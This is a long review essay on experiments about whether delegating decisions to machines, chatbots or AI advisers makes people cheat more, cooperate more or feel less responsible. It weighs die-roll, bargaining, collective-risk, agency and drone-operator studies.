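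The last reply is that the typical participant probably knew what they were asking for when they chose training data. A separate group of people looked at the three sets of examples and predicted what a program trained on each would do, and the most common prediction was accurate for every set. This result doesn't show that every participant knew, and it slightly weakens the deniability argument, because the person who picked the third set could see the invented sixes in it.

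By the press release's figures, between 28% and 43% of participants turned the dial all the way to profit. Even if we count only these people as cheating, that is several times the 5% who told any lie when they reported the rolls themselves, so we can safely say that the dial increases cheating. The estimate that it does so by 80 percentage points depends on reading every middle setting as a request to lie, and I would treat it as an upper limit.

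### People who could have reported the rolls themselves

In Study 2, Köbis and colleagues offered each interface to about 200 people and let them decide whether to use it. About half delegated in each case: 104 of 195 when they had to write rules, 103 of 201 when they could choose training data, and 99 of 200 when they could set the dial. If people wanted cover for cheating, more of them should have delegated when the interface provided it.

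This weakens the idea that people seek deniability. It does less to weaken the idea that they use deniability once they have it, since those who delegated were just as dishonest as the people in Study 1 who had no choice. The default effect in the dictator game looks similar, in that people used a ready-made excuse but seldom took the trouble to create one.

Letting people choose whether to delegate also creates a statistical problem. Those who delegated may have differed from those who didn't, so comparing them with the whole control group mixes the effect of the interface with differences in who chose it. Study 1 doesn't have this problem, so the causal claim has to rest on it. The close match between the two studies suggests that delegation didn't especially attract cheats. This is reassuring, but also a little odd if the interface really does offer people something they want.

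When delegation is voluntary, the overall rate of dishonesty also depends on how many people delegate. If the 101 people who turned down the dial were as honest as the control group, about five of them would have lied. Adding about 84 of the 99 who used it gives 89 out of 200, or roughly 45%. The same calculation gives about 16% when people are offered the rule form. An employer who makes a goal-setting tool available should expect less dishonesty than the headline figure of 85%, at least while staff can easily do the job themselves.

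### Not knowing and not saying

The four conditions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of deniability. Filling in six rules, picking one of three datasets and sliding a dial are different tasks, and any of the differences might affect the results. Engelmann and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original experiments, make this criticism, so they gave all 788 of their participants the dial and changed two things about it.

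Half of the participants could preview what the program would do in a table showing ten example rolls, the reports the program would make at the chosen setting, and both totals. Separately, half saw the usual labels on the dial, while the others saw its ends labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

The preview did not make people more honest, though it should have if people cheat with a dial because they can avoid knowing what it does. On a scale from 1 for full honesty to 7 for full cheating, the average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants did use the preview table. They tried out between seven and eight settings on average, compared with about three without it, and they predicted their pay more accurately.

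Labels that mentioned cheating lowered the average dial setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people choosing the honest end rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing the other end fell from 31% to 20%.

These results favour a narrower version of the argument. People cheated even when they knew the reports would be false, but they did so more readily if nobody called it cheating. This could also explain a puzzling result from the original research. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for cheating, much as with explicit rules, even though they could be as vague as they liked. They had to find their own words for what they wanted, whereas people using the dial were given respectable wording.

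Even the narrower version leaves a lot unexplained. With "maximize cheating" printed at one end of the scale, participants could hardly deny what they were asking for. Yet 70% still moved away from the honest end, far more than the quarter who cheated with explicit rules. The seven-point scale probably accounts for part of this, since a fifth of participants chose the exact middle whichever labels they saw. The label may also have reassured some people that the researchers didn't object to cheating, because they had built a setting for it.

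The evidence for a lower moral cost is also indirect, since it comes almost entirely from what people did. With the neutral labels, participants thought it more permissible to choose a high setting and felt that they had been more honest. The argument predicts this, but so would Spiekermann's more charitable reading, if people sincerely see nothing wrong in maximising profit. Guilt would be a better test, but it was low in every condition, and neither the preview nor the labels changed it. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions in all of their main studies and found no clear interpretation of the answers.

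No independent team appears to have published a replication of the dial experiment by late 2026. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) is the closest study, though it addresses a different question. Participants reported their own die rolls, and either a person or a machine checked the reports. In some conditions participants knew the rules for detecting and punishing false reports, and in others they didn't. When they didn't know the rules, they cheated by larger amounts when a machine was checking than when a person was. The researchers suggest that an opaque machine makes it easier to justify behaviour that people would otherwise find wrong. But participants who didn't know the rules also had to guess their chances of getting caught, and they may have thought that a machine would catch less.

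## The view that acting through a machine can make people fairer

People who instruct a machine have to decide what it should do before the situation arises, which could make them fairer. For example, a driver who is running late may refuse to let another car merge, but when choosing a setting for a self-driving car the evening before, the same driver is under no pressure and has to pick a rule for all future merges. On this view, people act more fairly because they are thinking in general terms and away from temptation.

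In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) tested this prediction against the opposite one. People tend to treat distant others less fairly, and a machine adds distance, so programming one could make them more selfish. But programming also requires them to find rules that work in every situation that might arise, which could lead them to consider the other side's position. De Melo and colleagues use "programming" to mean giving high-level instructions, not writing code.

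### Bargaining through an agent

The first of their four experiments used two bargaining games. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers another player, the responder, a share of some money. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50%, and responders usually reject offers of around 20%. In the *impunity game*, the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer, so the proposer has no financial reason to be generous.

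Proposers made higher offers when a software agent acted for them than when they dealt with the other player directly. In the second experiment, participants responded to scripted unfair offers and rejected more of them when they acted through an agent. The fourth experiment was a longer negotiation over several issues with an opponent who kept making unfair offers. Participants who programmed agents by giving example responses to various offers reached agreement less often than those who negotiated directly.

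De Melo and colleagues count all of this as fairer behaviour, but only the proposers were being generous, while the others were rejecting deals that were bad for themselves. Rejecting a bad deal in a single ultimatum game costs the responder money and upholds a norm of fairness, but in a long negotiation it can also be a way of holding out for more. Much of this evidence could equally be described as tougher behaviour, and earlier negotiation research had found that people programmed agents to be more demanding than they were in person.

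The third experiment matters most here because some participants decided in advance without using a machine. They considered the possible offers and stated their decisions before the game began, which economists call the *strategy method*. They accepted fewer unfair offers than people who responded in the moment, much like participants who used an agent. The die-roll experiments lacked this comparison. In bargaining, the effect seems to come from deciding early, and de Melo and colleagues accept that it may not be specific to machines. A person who left written instructions with a human assistant might also accept fewer unfair offers.

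However, this test covered only responders. Proposers in the ultimatum game move first with or without an agent, so they never have an offer to react to. Deciding early is therefore a less convincing explanation for their generosity, which is the clearest example of fairness in the evidence.

### Turning off the air conditioning

The same three researchers published a second set of experiments in 2019, on cooperation between people in self-driving cars. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans recruited online each played with three other people. In a computer simulation, their car stopped and they had to decide whether to run the air conditioning or cooperate by turning it off to save energy. The choice was a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone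 does better if all cooperate. Half of the participants chose in the moment and half programmed the car in advance. Both groups went through the scenario ten times.

The participants who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish they had rated themselves. With about 48 people in each condition, this experiment alone would be weak evidence, but four more followed. The five had 1,225 participants in total, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

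The second experiment was designed to find the cause. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, programming made selfish short-term rewards less relevant to people, which led them to cooperate more. Pacific Standard illustrates this with a hot driver reaching for the switch, but the experiment was an online simulation, and the short-term reward was whatever the game paid for the selfish choice in that round.

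In the third experiment, participants could reprogram the car during the game, and they still cooperated more than people who drove themselves. This suggests that programming affects cooperation by changing how people think when they decide, rather than by committing them to a decision they can't reverse. However, some participants may not have bothered to change their settings.

Participants also adjusted their programs to how the other players behaved, rather than cooperating regardless. The last experiment replaced the cars with an abstract dilemma and found the same effect. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a study in a Chinese setting, also found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance.

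### Saving a shared pot

Another group of researchers found a similar result using a game about avoiding a shared loss, the *collective-risk dilemma*, which Milinski and colleagues devised. In the standard version, six players each start with 40 units of money and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a high chance (90% in the version discussed here) that they all lose everything.

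An equal share of the target is 20 units, half of what each player has. A player who gives nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference, but keeps only 4 on average if the group fails. Groups often fail because players hold back to see what the others will do, or stop giving once they feel others have let them down.

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues had participants hand all of these decisions to a software agent. Some chose a ready-made agent and others programmed their own. Groups that delegated contributed more and reached the target more often. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and artificial agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

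Fernández Domingos and colleagues favour the commitment version of the argument. Once people have given an agent its instructions, they can't give in to the temptation to hold back in the sixth round, or react out of offence when another player gives nothing. But here too the effect doesn't seem to depend on people being unable to change their instructions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which participants could revise their programs. They kept aiming for the target, and a bad first round discouraged them less than it did people playing for themselves.

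These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they look. The people-only groups used for comparison came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to delegate or to play for themselves. With a 90% risk of losing everything, contributing also helps protect a player's own money, so a selfish player who thought clearly might contribute too. Han and colleagues point out that players in the delegating groups ended with very unequal amounts, and that most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. If people are free to refuse to delegate, many may never get the benefit.

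### When people who used AI gave less

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let participants choose whether to use a machine. Each had $10 to divide with a recipient, as in the dictator game, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of participants did. They gave significantly less than those who didn't.

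Since the participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, those who had already decided to keep more of the money may have been the ones who wanted its help. This is less likely to be the full explanation because people classed as prosocial, who generally care about what others get, were more likely to involve ChatGPT than people who mostly look after themselves. If the prosocial people had behaved as usual, the group that used ChatGPT should have given more. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that prosocial people feel worse about being selfish and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility.

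Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. This fits the argument, but people could have decided that ChatGPT was responsible after using it, as an excuse. To isolate the effect of seeing ChatGPT as responsible, the researchers ran a control condition in which an ordinary program followed the same steps.

Inês Terrucha, who worked on the collective-risk experiments, and Nils Köbis, who led the die-roll research, have results that are harder to reconcile with either side's view. They are running a series of four games planned for 3,200 people, and RC Trust, the German research centre where they work, described the first results in *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026). Participants decide for themselves in one situation, have to delegate in another, and can choose whether to delegate in a third. When they delegate, they write rules,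 set goals, pick training data or write a prompt for a language model.

Delegating made people more generous in the dictator game, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman saw the reverse. It made them less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, the opposite of what happened with the cars. Cooperation also fell in the *stag hunt*, where cooperating pays best but only if the other player does it too, and in the *snowdrift game*, where each player would rather the other did the work but would do it alone if necessary. Across all four games, people were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more money.

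These results are early and combine several kinds of agent that may have different effects, but they make it hard to claim that programming a machine generally promotes cooperation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the wider literature, also finds no consistent effect of AI on cooperation.

### How the other side reacts

A person who gives a machine fair instructions may still be treated less fairly in return. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play two-player games. Participants showed less fairness, trust and cooperation when they knew that ChatGPT had taken over their partner's decision. This change was in the people facing ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that delegating makes people selfish. The mistaken expectation that agents would contribute little to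 the shared fund might produce a similar reaction.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that participants behaved normally when they were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. Many also handed their own decisions to ChatGPT, often in secret. Secrecy avoids the bad reaction others have when they know an AI is involved, so even people who mean to use the machine fairly have a reason to hide it.

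### Rules, other people and the chance to lie

The experiments differ in what people handed over, whom their choices affected and whether lying was possible.

| Experiment | What the person settled | Who lost from selfishness | Could people lie? | Effect of using a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum and impunity games | Offers, or which offers to accept | The other player | No | Higher offers, more rejections |
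| Air-conditioning dilemma | When the car cooperates | Three other players | No | More cooperation |
| Collective risk | Which agent, or its rules | The whole group | No | More groups reached the target |
| Splitting $10 | Whether to involve ChatGPT | The recipient | No | Users gave less |
| Terrucha and Köbis's four games | Rules, goals, data or a prompt | The other player | No | More giving, less cooperation |
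| Die rolls with explicit rules | What to report for each face | The researchers' budget | Yes | Less honesty |

People may behave well when they specify what the machine does and badly when they leave the choice to it. The best support for this guess comes from *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023), in which 150 pairs of people remotely drove small robotic cars towards each other and had to work out who would give way. Automatic braking, which left that decision to the drivers, made them give way more. With automatic steering, which swerved for them, they never developed the habit of taking turns, and the effect lasted after the assistance was switched off.

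But specifying a machine's behaviour clearly isn't enough to make people fairer. Terrucha and Köbis's participants kept full control of their agents and still cooperated less in three games. People who wrote explicit rules for the die-roll program specified every report and still cheated more than people who reported for themselves.

The lack of a visible victim may explain part of that last result. Thinking through every case can lead people to consider another player's position, but the die task has no other player, and a false report costs only the researchers money. The lack of a victim can't explain the result of the $10 experiment, which had a real recipient, although ChatGPT took over contact with that person.

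None of the experiments that found fairer behaviour gave people a chance to lie. Keeping $9 out of $10 is selfish, but the rules allow it. Someone could become more generous when planning ahead and remain just as willing to misreport a number.

Planning ahead might even encourage misreporting. In the bargaining games, the quick response is to take the money on offer, but someone who thinks beforehand may decide to insist on fairness. The quick response in the die-roll task is to copy the number on the screen, and planning may give people time to notice that they could report a six whatever the die shows. This is conjecture, but it would explain why writing rules made people fairer in the bargaining games and less honest in the die-roll task.

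## Does feeling less in control lead people to behave worse?

People report less control when a machine shares in an act. This would explain cheating only if a weaker sense of agency lowers felt responsibility, and lower felt responsibility loosens people's restraint. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people work with automated systems, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) suggest that losing the sense of agency could be a form of moral disengagement, which would disturb the way people normally regulate their behaviour.

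Even if all three links hold, the effect on conduct could be very small. Suppose each link is a correlation of 0.4, an invented figure but a respectable one in psychology, and nothing else connects machines to conduct. The correlation between using a machine and behaving badly would then be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06. A study would need around 1,900 people to detect that reliably, so small studies that find no change in conduct can't refute the argument.

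Machines don't always lower people's sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which people moved a dot on a screen, and the dot responded with a delay. Participants felt more agency when the computer carried out only their correct commands.

### What binding measures

Some of the evidence that machines weaken the sense of agency comes from intentional binding. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether binding depends on intention. Participants wore a headset that showed a virtual hand and a button. In one condition they pressed the button with their own hand. In another they kept still, watched the virtual hand press the button, and felt the press on their finger. In a third the button went down by itself. A tone followed every press, and participants estimated the delay between the press and the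 tone.

Binding was as strong when people watched the hand as when they pressed the button, and weaker when the button moved by itself. But in a follow-up, people reported more agency when they had pressed the button themselves. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post about the experiment, explains binding as an ordinary inference about causes. On this account, the brain estimates when an event happened by averaging the available clues, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, and it perceives events that seem to share a cause as closer together in time.

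This explanation would also account for why people sometimes show binding when they only watch someone else move, as in *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* (2013). *The developmental profile of temporal binding* (2020) describes research in which children aged 4 to 11 showed similar binding whether they or a machine started the sequence. If the same were true of adults, binding couldn't be used to measure how machines affect the sense of agency, but the adult evidence is mixed.

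Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, defended the traditional view by repeating the virtual-reality experiment. They suspected that the original design had hidden a real difference by presenting short and long delays in random order, which makes people's estimates drift towards the middle of the range. They grouped the delays into blocks instead. On average, their 26 participants estimated the delay at 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 308 when it moved by itself and 335 when they watched the virtual hand. Binding was therefore strongest for intentional presses.

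The researchers then returned to random order, expecting the difference to shrink, but intentional presses still produced stronger binding. A closer copy of the original experiment also failed to reproduce its result. Both failures cast doubt on the original finding that binding is equally strong without intention. Drifting estimates probably don't explain that finding, though, since random order didn't remove the difference.

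Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, offer a different defence. They accept that binding can occur without intentional action, and conclude that researchers should only compare conditions that differ in one respect. In their experiments, people press the same key with the same delays, either by choice or because someone tells them to, so any difference in binding should come from having a choice. Experiments with machines rarely meet this standard, because automation tends to change what people see and do as well as what they choose.

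Researchers still disagree about how binding relates to the sense of agency. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) describes the link as debated, and *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) calls the idea that binding measures the sense of agency a common misinterpretation. However, *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026) reports that binding and reported agency both fell when mirror-gazing made people feel detached from themselves. This suggests some connection between the two, although feeling detached might also affect how people judge time.

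### Acting under orders

The main evidence that the sense of agency and felt responsibility decline together comes from experiments without machines. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) had pairs of people take turns as agent and victim. On each of 60 trials, the agent could earn a little money by pressing a key that took money from the victim or, in a second group, gave the victim a painful electric shock. The agent chose freely in one condition, while in the other the experimenter stood next to the agent and told them what to do on every trial.

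A tone followed each press, and agents estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Their estimates under orders did not differ from those in a control condition with passive movements. In a second experiment, which used only shocks, the estimates were 366 milliseconds when agents chose freely and about 425 under orders. Those agents also rated their responsibility at 87% when free and 35% under orders. Brain recordings showed a weaker early response to the tone under orders, which Caspar and colleagues interpret as reduced processing of what the action had caused.

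Such a large drop in felt responsibility is hard to dismiss, but a weaker sense of agency may not have caused it. People who have just followed an order have an obvious reason to hold the experimenter responsible, however the key press felt. The experimenter also watched the agent closely in the orders condition and looked away in the other, which might have affected both measures. And because the experimenter decided how many shocks an agent gave under orders, the comparison can't show whether feeling less agency makes people more willing to hurt someone.

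In the 2021 experiment, agents felt less responsible under orders, but their average binding barely changed. Caspar and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 agents while they chose freely or followed recorded orders. The average responsibility rating was 855 on the sliding scale when agents chose freely and 316 when they followed orders, but they underestimated the delay by 73 milliseconds in the first case and 74 in the second. Among 25 people who did the task outside the scanner, the underestimate shrank from 192 to 176 milliseconds under orders, a much smaller change than in 2016.

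The two measures were somewhat related. People in the scanner whose binding fell more under orders also tended to report a larger drop in responsibility, with a correlation of 0.38, so differences in one measure accounted for about 14% of the differences in the other. But *The anti-anxiety drug lorazepam changes implicit behaviors but not explicit evaluations* (2022) found that lorazepam affected the indirect measure of agency under authority without affecting what people reported.

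### Giving orders to a person or a robot

Someone who delegates a task is more like the person giving orders than the person following them. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied order-giving in groups of three women, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. Sometimes the agent decided whether to shock the victim while the commander watched, and sometimes the commander decided and the agent had to obey.

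Commanders estimated the delay between the agent's key press and the tone at 477 milliseconds when they gave the order and 475 when they only watched. When the same women chose freely and pressed the key themselves, they estimated it at 437. If a shorter estimate indicates a stronger sense of agency, they felt no more agency when giving orders than when watching. Yet as commanders they rated their responsibility at about 82%, not significantly below the 89% they reported as free agents.

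Pagliari and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this line of work that giving orders inevitably reduces the sense of responsibility. The ratings in this experiment don't support that. Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders reported the responsibility they thought they ought to feel. That's possible, but the researchers acknowledge that the binding may have been weak simply because the commanders spoke while the agents pressed the key.

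The commanders didn't behave consistently worse, either. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, 31.6 against 29.2 out of 60. In a second experiment, where commanders gave orders by pressing a key, participants chose fewer as commanders, 31.3 against 36.3. The researchers found no sign that people whose sense of agency fell more when commanding gave more extra shocks in that role.

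*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) added a robot, a simple mechanical device. Participants ordered either the robot or a person to press a button, and earned €0.05 for every shock the victim received. In a third condition, they passed the experimenter's orders on to a human agent. The first study, done in a brain scanner, had 38 participants in the behavioural analysis, and the second had 48.

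| Role | Shocks out of 60, first and second study | Felt responsibility, first and second study |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding a person | 24.3 and 22.5 | 81% and 76% |
| Commanding a robot | 24.1 and 22.6 | 82% and 86% |
| Relaying orders to a person | 24.6 and 27.5 (the experimenter ordered 30) | 56% and 56% |

People gave the robot almost exactly as many orders to shock as they gave the person. How responsible they felt didn't clearly differ in the first study. In the second, they felt significantly more responsible when they used the robot, and their brains responded more strongly to the victim's pain. Binding didn't differ significantly between the three roles in that study. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can pass some of their responsibility to a human agent but not to a simple machine.

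These results don't fit the idea that acting through a machine makes people feel less responsible. But the robot only carried out a decision the participant had already made. People might well feel less responsible when a system helps make the decision.

### Drone operators with an AI adviser

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) tested that kind of system by asking 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. A simulated radar screen showed the positions of allies and sometimes an enemy. If the cadets held fire when an enemy was present, five allies died. Attacking killed the enemy but would probably also kill allies who were very close. In some trials the cadets had no help, in others a system gave them information, and in others it recommended what to do.

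Salatino and colleagues predicted that agency and responsibility would fall as the system became more autonomous, and that the cadets would attack more. But more attacks wouldn't necessarily mean worse behavior, because holding fire could also lead to deaths.

The main experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), again used cadets and compared an aggressive AI, a conservative AI and no AI. In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. But binding was stronger in morally difficult trials than in the others, which the researchers interpret as a stronger sense of agency.

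The cadets rated themselves less responsible with both AIs, which supports the claim that machine advice reduces felt responsibility. But this drop doesn't explain why their decisions depended on how the AI behaved, since it occurred with the conservative AI too. A simpler explanation is that the cadets gave weight to the advice. People can follow advice because they trust it, without becoming less morally restrained.

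In a later experiment, *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, with more or less time to choose. The AI's suggestions were sometimes obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure didn't increase this effect. Participants also felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially when they had little time. They seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake.

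Felt responsibility dropped more under time pressure, yet people didn't follow bad advice more often. This doesn't fit well with the argument that people restrain themselves less when they feel less responsible. The drop may have been too small to affect their choices, or people may have been just as careful while judging that the AI deserved part of the blame.

In an Australian experiment, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*) had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without a system that detected objects on the screen and gave them labels such as "person" or "vehicle". The labels made no significant difference to their decisions.

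Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. Their system also labelled what was there without recommending whether to shoot. Together with the Belgian results, this suggests that an AI affects such decisions mainly when it recommends an action or provides information that people can't easily see for themselves. The Australian experiment was designed to measure choices, so it can't show whether the labels affected anyone's sense of agency or responsibility.

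### Feelings and conduct in the same people

The 2022 study of commanders provides the best evidence that these feelings are correlated with conduct. Among its 48 participants, those who felt more responsible tended to order fewer shocks (r = −0.39). Among the 28 with usable time estimates, those with weaker binding tended to order more shocks (r = 0.44). Because that group is so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

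Caspar and colleagues scored each time estimate against the same person's average over all trials. The scores therefore compare a person's binding as a commander with their binding when relaying orders. They don't show whether people who ordered many shocks felt less agency than others did.

The correlation with responsibility is easier to interpret, but it has several possible explanations. Feeling responsible may have led participants to order fewer shocks. Participants rated their responsibility at the end of each condition, so those who had ordered many shocks may have played it down. Callous people may also both order more shocks and feel less responsible for them. Across the first two studies, participants who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire ordered more shocks.

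The robot condition provides a check on the first explanation. In the second study, felt responsibility was about 11 percentage points higher with the robot than with the human agent. If the correlation of −0.39 reflected the effect of responsibility on conduct, people should have ordered about four fewer shocks out of 60 with the robot, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. They ordered almost the same number. Using a robot might have had an opposite effect that cancelled out the difference, but the result favours the other two explanations.

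The evidence linking guilt to intended honesty is clearer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* (2022), 128 people considered whether they would report a billing error to a waitress or to an AI. They expected to feel less guilty about not telling the AI, and were less willing to report the error to it. Once the researchers accounted for guilt, whether the error would be reported to a human or an AI no longer made a significant difference to participants' intentions.

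However, people who say they would feel guilty about staying silent are almost bound to say they would speak up. The researchers also measured what people intended, not what they did, and the AI dealt with the customer rather than acting as a go-between for them. In the die-roll experiments, where the cheating was real, moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

Another study measured both agency and moral judgement in the same people. Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues, in *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* (2023), tested 70 people and found that those with stronger binding and higher agency ratings judged others more harshly for causing harm by accident. The study was not about the participants' own conduct, and someone can be strict about other people's accidents and still lie for money.

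### Changing the feeling and nothing else

To show that feeling less in control makes people behave worse, an experiment would have to change how much control people feel without changing their options, their pay, the advice they get or their excuses. None of the experiments described here does this. Orders tell people what to do, an AI adviser influences their decision, and a delegation dial changes what they must say.

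One possible experiment would give everyone the same dial for the die-roll task, then randomly assign half of them a display that follows the dial immediately and the rest a display that lags by an irregular fraction of a second. The dial settings would affect the reports in exactly the same way in both groups. People feel less control when effects arrive late, so the lag should weaken their sense of agency without changing the temptation to cheat.

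The lag might also make the program seem unreliable, which would give people an excuse. The researchers would need to tell everyone that the lag affected only the display, and check that both groups could predict the program's reports equally well. They should also collect the ratings of control and responsibility from a separate set of participants assigned to the same two versions, so that the questions and the cheating couldn't affect each other.

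If the lag lowered both ratings and cheating also increased, that would be good evidence that the feeling matters. If the ratings fell but cheating did not increase, the argument would fail at its last step, at least for small lies about money. Mirror-gazing could serve as a second test, but it may also alter mood and attention. Training people to feel responsible may reveal to them how the experimenter wants them to behave.

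The experiment would also need to be much larger than most experiments on agency. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in honesty from 50% to 40%, it would need about 390 people using each version of the dial, plus the separate participants who give the ratings.

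## Is a machine go-between worse than a human one?

Most delegation experiments compare people who used a machine with people who did the job themselves. If those who used the machine behave worse, the cause could be the machine or handing the job to anyone. An experiment needs human go-betweens to separate the two, and economists had studied those before they turned to machines.

### Hiring someone to be selfish

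Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly shared money with a recipient, either deciding the amount themselves or hiring someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired go-betweens decided, often close to nothing. A principal who hires a go-between never has to ask for a mean split and can simply avoid hiring anyone who was generous last time.

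The usual explanation, summarised in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), is that the principal feels less responsible and the go-between feels they are only carrying out orders. The paper's experiment tested whether the people who lose out also blame the principal less. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, dividing 20 points worth about $2.40 each. One player, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and a second player and leave 1 each for the other two. In some versions, the dictator could hand the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two, picked at random, could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players.

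In another version, the dictator could hand the choice only to a computerised die. Everyone knew the die would pick the unfair split 40% of the time, which was how often the human go-betweens had picked it. The table gives the average number of points the losing players took from the dictator after an unfair split.

| Available go-between | Dictator chose the unfair split | Go-between chose it |
|---|---|---|
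| Another player | 4.27 | 1.31 |
| Computerised die | 4.64 | 2.98 |

Using a person cut the dictator's punishment by about 70%, but using the die cut it by only about a third. The die is a very simple machine, and nobody could instruct it, but the result suggests that a go-between protects its user from punishment better when it can be blamed for making a choice. The experiments by Caspar and colleagues partly fit this pattern. In one of the two studies, people who ordered electric shocks felt more responsible when they gave the order to a robot than when they gave it to a person.

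Avoiding punishment was also the main reason to use a go-between. When the losing players could punish, 56% of dictators handed the choice to the other player, compared with only 17% when nobody could punish. If people mainly wanted to spare their own conscience, the second figure should have been higher.

However, letting dictators delegate didn't clearly make the results more unfair. When punishment was possible, 38% of groups ended up with the unfair split if dictators had to decide for themselves, and 39% if they could delegate. Without punishment, the figures were 65% and 80%, but with about 35 groups in each version, chance could easily produce that difference. Hamman and colleagues did find worse outcomes with delegation, probably because their principals could choose whom to hire. Bartling and Fischbacher assigned the go-between at random, and most go-betweens who were given the choice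 chose fairly.

### The same request to a person and a chatbot

Language models allow a closer comparison, because a person and a machine can receive the same written instructions. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people in the United States complete the die-roll task in three ways, in random order. Participants reported ten rolls themselves, wrote instructions for another person to report them, and wrote instructions for a chatbot to do so. One of the three, chosen at random, determined their pay. Beforehand, they watched short videos of honest reporting, partial cheating and full cheating, so everyone knew that the chatbot could follow a request to cheat. Afterwards, they stated what they had wanted each go-between to report for each roll.

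The researchers found no evidence for their prediction that people would ask for less cheating from a human than from a machine. By the principals' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the difference between human and machine go-betweens could have been due to chance. Outside raters, who didn't know whether an instruction was meant for a person or a machine, saw no difference either. But they thought 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, so either the principals understated what they had wanted or the raters read too much into loose wording.

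Having each person write both instructions makes the comparison more precise, but it may also hide a difference. Someone who has just written "report the real numbers" for a person may write the same for the chatbot to save effort or to be consistent.

The fourth study used a tax task with higher moral stakes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their earnings, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. Most strongly supported the charity. Here, participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the person to declare 85.0%. Because the same participants wrote both instructions, even this small difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

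Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would be a lot of money across a whole country's tax returns. But the difference is weak evidence about how people think of machines. Outside raters again saw no difference between the two sets of instructions. The researchers also had to drop 257 of the 993 people they recruited because their instructions made no sense. Most of these people had misunderstood the task and asked for things like a different tax rate. Another 41 were excluded because they were probably bots. The remaining 695 may not be typical of people giving instructions to software.

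The principals' ratings of their own guilt again followed no clear pattern, so they don't show whether asking a machine to cheat felt easier than asking a person.

### Sharing a selfish decision

A different experiment made the machine a partner in the decision. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people choose between an equal split, which gave everyone 5 units, and a selfish one, which gave the person deciding 6 and the recipient 1. About 60 people decided alone, 60 with another person and 60 with a computer. In the joint versions, the selfish split went ahead only if both partners chose it.

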